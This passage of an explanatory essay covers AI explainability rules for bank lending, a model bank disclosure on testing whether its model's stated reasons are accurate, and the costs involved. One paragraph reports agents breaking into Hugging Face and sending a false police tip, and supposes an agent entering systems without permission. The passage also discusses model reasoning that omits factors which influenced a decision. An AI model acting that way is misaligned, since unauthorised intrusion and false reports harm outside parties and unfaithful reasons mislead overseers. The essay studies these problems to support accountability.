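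In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England published joint practices on AI in November 2026 that cover cyber security but not explanations. According to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026), they are non-binding, and the regulators issued them because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack that exploits it.

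The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, is more relevant. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and AI testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes the examples as help in applying existing rules. Prickett (2026), in *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*, reports that the FCA urged firms to focus on resilience and consumer outcomes.

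The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which followed on 24 November, sets out expectations for firms that offer AI agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is mainly worried about agents that go beyond providing information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. O'Hanlon (2026) adds in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that firms must communicate transparently. Like the refused applicant, a customer whose agent picks an expensive loan may see only the model's own account of its choice.

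Existing FCA rules also require firms' communications to be clear, fair and not misleading. A bank could break that rule by writing to an applicant "Your postcode played no part" without test results to support the claim, even though the rule doesn't mention AI.

| Rule | True causes of a decision | Documentation | Something to contest | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment | Yes, in an intelligible form | Not the main purpose | Yes | Now |
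| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | No | Yes, including limitations | No | From 2 December 2027 for credit |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements | No | Yes | Apparently since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code's Model Report | No | Yes | No | For developers that follow the code |
| US rules on refusing credit | Yes, the principal reasons | Not the main purpose | Partly, since the applicant can spot errors | Now |
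| Canada's Guideline E-23 | No | Yes | No | From 1 May 2027 |
| FCA publications of October and November 2026 | No | Partly | Partly, through clear communication | Now, under existing rules |

A chain of thought alone is not enough for any of these, but it can be part of the documentation and can suggest reasons that the bank can then test.

### Does accountability need readable reasoning?

Some lawyers want to preserve readable reasoning for the broader purpose of accountability. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI undermines accountability when people can't monitor it, and that developers must not make their models more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise. They begin with incidents from 2026, in which OpenAI's agents conspired over several days to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip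 to a real police department.

After an incident, readable reasoning can help investigators decide who is responsible. Suppose an agent enters a computer system without permission. Its chain of thought might show that it misread an instruction, followed an instruction it should have refused, or deliberately evaded a restriction. The first might point to a badly written prompt, the second to the person who gave the instruction, and the third to how the developer trained the agent. Investigators would find it harder to tell these cases apart with only a log of the agent's actions.

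The argument is weaker for the bank, because an auditor has to test the model even if its reasoning never mentions the postcode. Regulators should still want developers to keep reasoning readable, but they should not treat a chain of thought that leaves out a forbidden factor as proof that the factor had no influence. Whatever the model wrote, the bank has to answer to regulators if changing the postcode changes 17 per cent of decisions.

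Other critics doubt that technical explanations do much for the people affected. Internal methods may reveal a fault that ordinary tests miss, but knowing how a model works doesn't settle whether a bank should be allowed to use it, which loans it should handle, who must watch for mistakes, or how an applicant can get a refusal overturned. Even a perfect explanation is little use to an applicant who has nobody to appeal to. When someone can check the output independently, a technical explanation may not be necessary.

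This is a good argument against treating explanations as a substitute for an appeal. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports it to some extent, because the Court based the right to an explanation mainly on the person's right to give their point of view and contest the decision. But an appeal also depends on accurate reasons. If the bank tells an applicant that it refused them because of debt when the real reason was their postcode, a challenge to the debt figure would fail because the figure was correct. The applicant may also spend a year paying off debts and then be refused again.

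### A statement about the loan model

Regulators may also ask what a bank's explanations are worth across all its decisions. A bank that wanted to sound reassuring might write:

> Our AI is fully explainable. It provides a complete record of its reasoning for every decision, and our staff have reviewed 5,000 of these records without finding an error. Three independent methods confirm that it does not use postcodes. It has passed every test since launch.

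An accurate statement is longer and less comfortable. This one, with invented results, assumes that the bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines:

> We use a language model to recommend decisions on personal loans, and a loan officer makes each decision. We claim that the reasons the model writes for a refusal usually mention the entries on the form that made a large difference to its recommendation. We do not claim that they describe how the model worked. This statement applies only to the model weights, prompt and settings that we fixed on 12 June 2026, which we have recorded so that you can reproduce the tests. We drew 300 cases at random from the 4,120 in which the model recommended refusal between 1 July and 30 September 2026. We ran each form 200 times unchanged and 200 times with each of ten entries changed, one at a time, and counted an entry as important if changing it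 lowered the refusal rate by at least 20 percentage points. The model's original reasons left out an important entry in 6 cases (2 per cent), and we are 95 per cent confident that the rate of omissions this test can detect is below 4 per cent. In two of the 6 cases, the missing entry was the postcode, and an officer has decided both applications again without the model. In another 21 cases, the model gave a reason that made no clear difference when we changed it. Those reasons may be false, or another entry may have been enough for refusal by itself. We also changed the postcode on 2,000 applications of all kinds. The recommendation changed in 124 cases, compared with 120 when we reran the same forms unchanged, a difference of 0.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval from −1.3 to 1.7). On 50 of these forms we swapped the model's internal activations for the postcode, and found no clear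 effect. Both methods used the same replacement postcodes and could miss an influence that reached the model through the rent or the employer's address, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two unrelated tests would give. We did not test applicants' names, combinations of entries, or forms in languages other than English. These tests do not show whether the model's reasons are fair or predict repayment. We will repeat all the tests before we change the model, prompt, settings or form, before we start lending to a new group of customers, and if 6 or more of the 100 explanations we check each quarter leave out an important entry. Your staff can examine the forms, the code and the results of every run.

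The first statement has the larger sample, but reading 5,000 explanations would not reveal that the model used postcodes if the explanations didn't mention them. The "three independent methods" might share an error, and no test can show that the model never uses postcodes. "Every test since launch" may cover several versions of the model, including some the bank no longer runs.

The accurate statement gives the regulator a figure to judge. At 2 per cent, about 80 of the 4,120 recommendations came with reasons that left out something important, and the number could be about 160 at the upper limit. A regulator could decide that this is too many and require the bank to test every refusal individually or to stop using the model's reasons in letters.

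The upper limit is the omission rate p at which 6 or fewer omissions in 300 cases would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

sum from k = 0 to 6 of C(300, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.039. The bank reports the limit as well as the 2 per cent because another random sample might easily have contained more omissions.

The 20-point threshold reduces false alarms. With 200 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between two refusal rates is at most √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, or 5 points. An entry with no effect would be flagged only if its measured difference were at least four standard errors from zero, which should happen about once in 30,000 comparisons, and the bank made 3,000. But the test would catch an effect of exactly 20 points only about half the time, and would miss most smaller ones. A regulator more worried about many small effects than a few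 large ones should ask for more runs and a lower threshold.

The quarterly check can reliably detect only a large change. If the omission rate stays at 2 per cent, the check will trigger an unnecessary retest in about 1.6 per cent of quarters, or in roughly one year out of 16. If the rate rises to 10 per cent, the check has about a 94 per cent chance of detecting the rise in a single quarter. If the rate rises only to 4 per cent, the chance is about one in five. The bank should give the regulator these figures too, because saying only that it checks every quarter would suggest closer monitoring than the check provides.

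### Cost and confidentiality

The cost of this testing seems reasonable for a bank that makes 100,000 lending decisions a year. The main test takes 300 × 11 × 200 = 660,000 runs, and the four quarterly checks together take another 880,000. If one run costs one cent, the computation costs about $15,400 a year, or about 15 cents per decision. The staff who design the tests and compare the results with the model's reasons would probably cost more than the computation.

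The burden is heavier for a small lender. A lender that could afford to check only 60 refusals, and found no omissions, could claim an upper limit of about 5 per cent on its omission rate. This claim is weaker, but OSFI's principle of proportionality allows a regulator to accept it from a lender that makes few decisions. Small lenders that use the same model could also share the cost of some tests, though each would still have to check its own prompt and customers.

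Honest reporting could put a bank at a disadvantage, because a bank that reports 6 omissions looks worse than a competitor that never looked for any. If regulators punish every reported failure, banks will learn to run weak tests. Regulators can reduce this incentive by requiring the same kind of test from every lender and by treating a missing test as worse than a low, well-measured failure rate.

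Confidentiality is a weaker reason for saying nothing. The accurate statement contains no weights, prompts or personal details about the applicant, so the bank could publish most of it. The forms and test records are more sensitive. For cases like CK's, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company which believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant can see. The Court also held that national law may not set a general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

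Banks may also fear that detailed explanations will help people cheat. Applicants who learn that certain employers' addresses count against them may invent a different address. The risk is real for entries the bank can't verify, but an applicant who pays off a loan to lower their debt ratio isn't cheating. The bank can tell an applicant which entries made the most difference in their case and give the regulator the complete results.

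A bank that uses a commercial model can't disclose information it never received, so it should tell the regulator that it tested only inputs and outputs. If the regulator considers this inadequate for lending decisions, the bank can negotiate for an audit or choose a model it can run itself.
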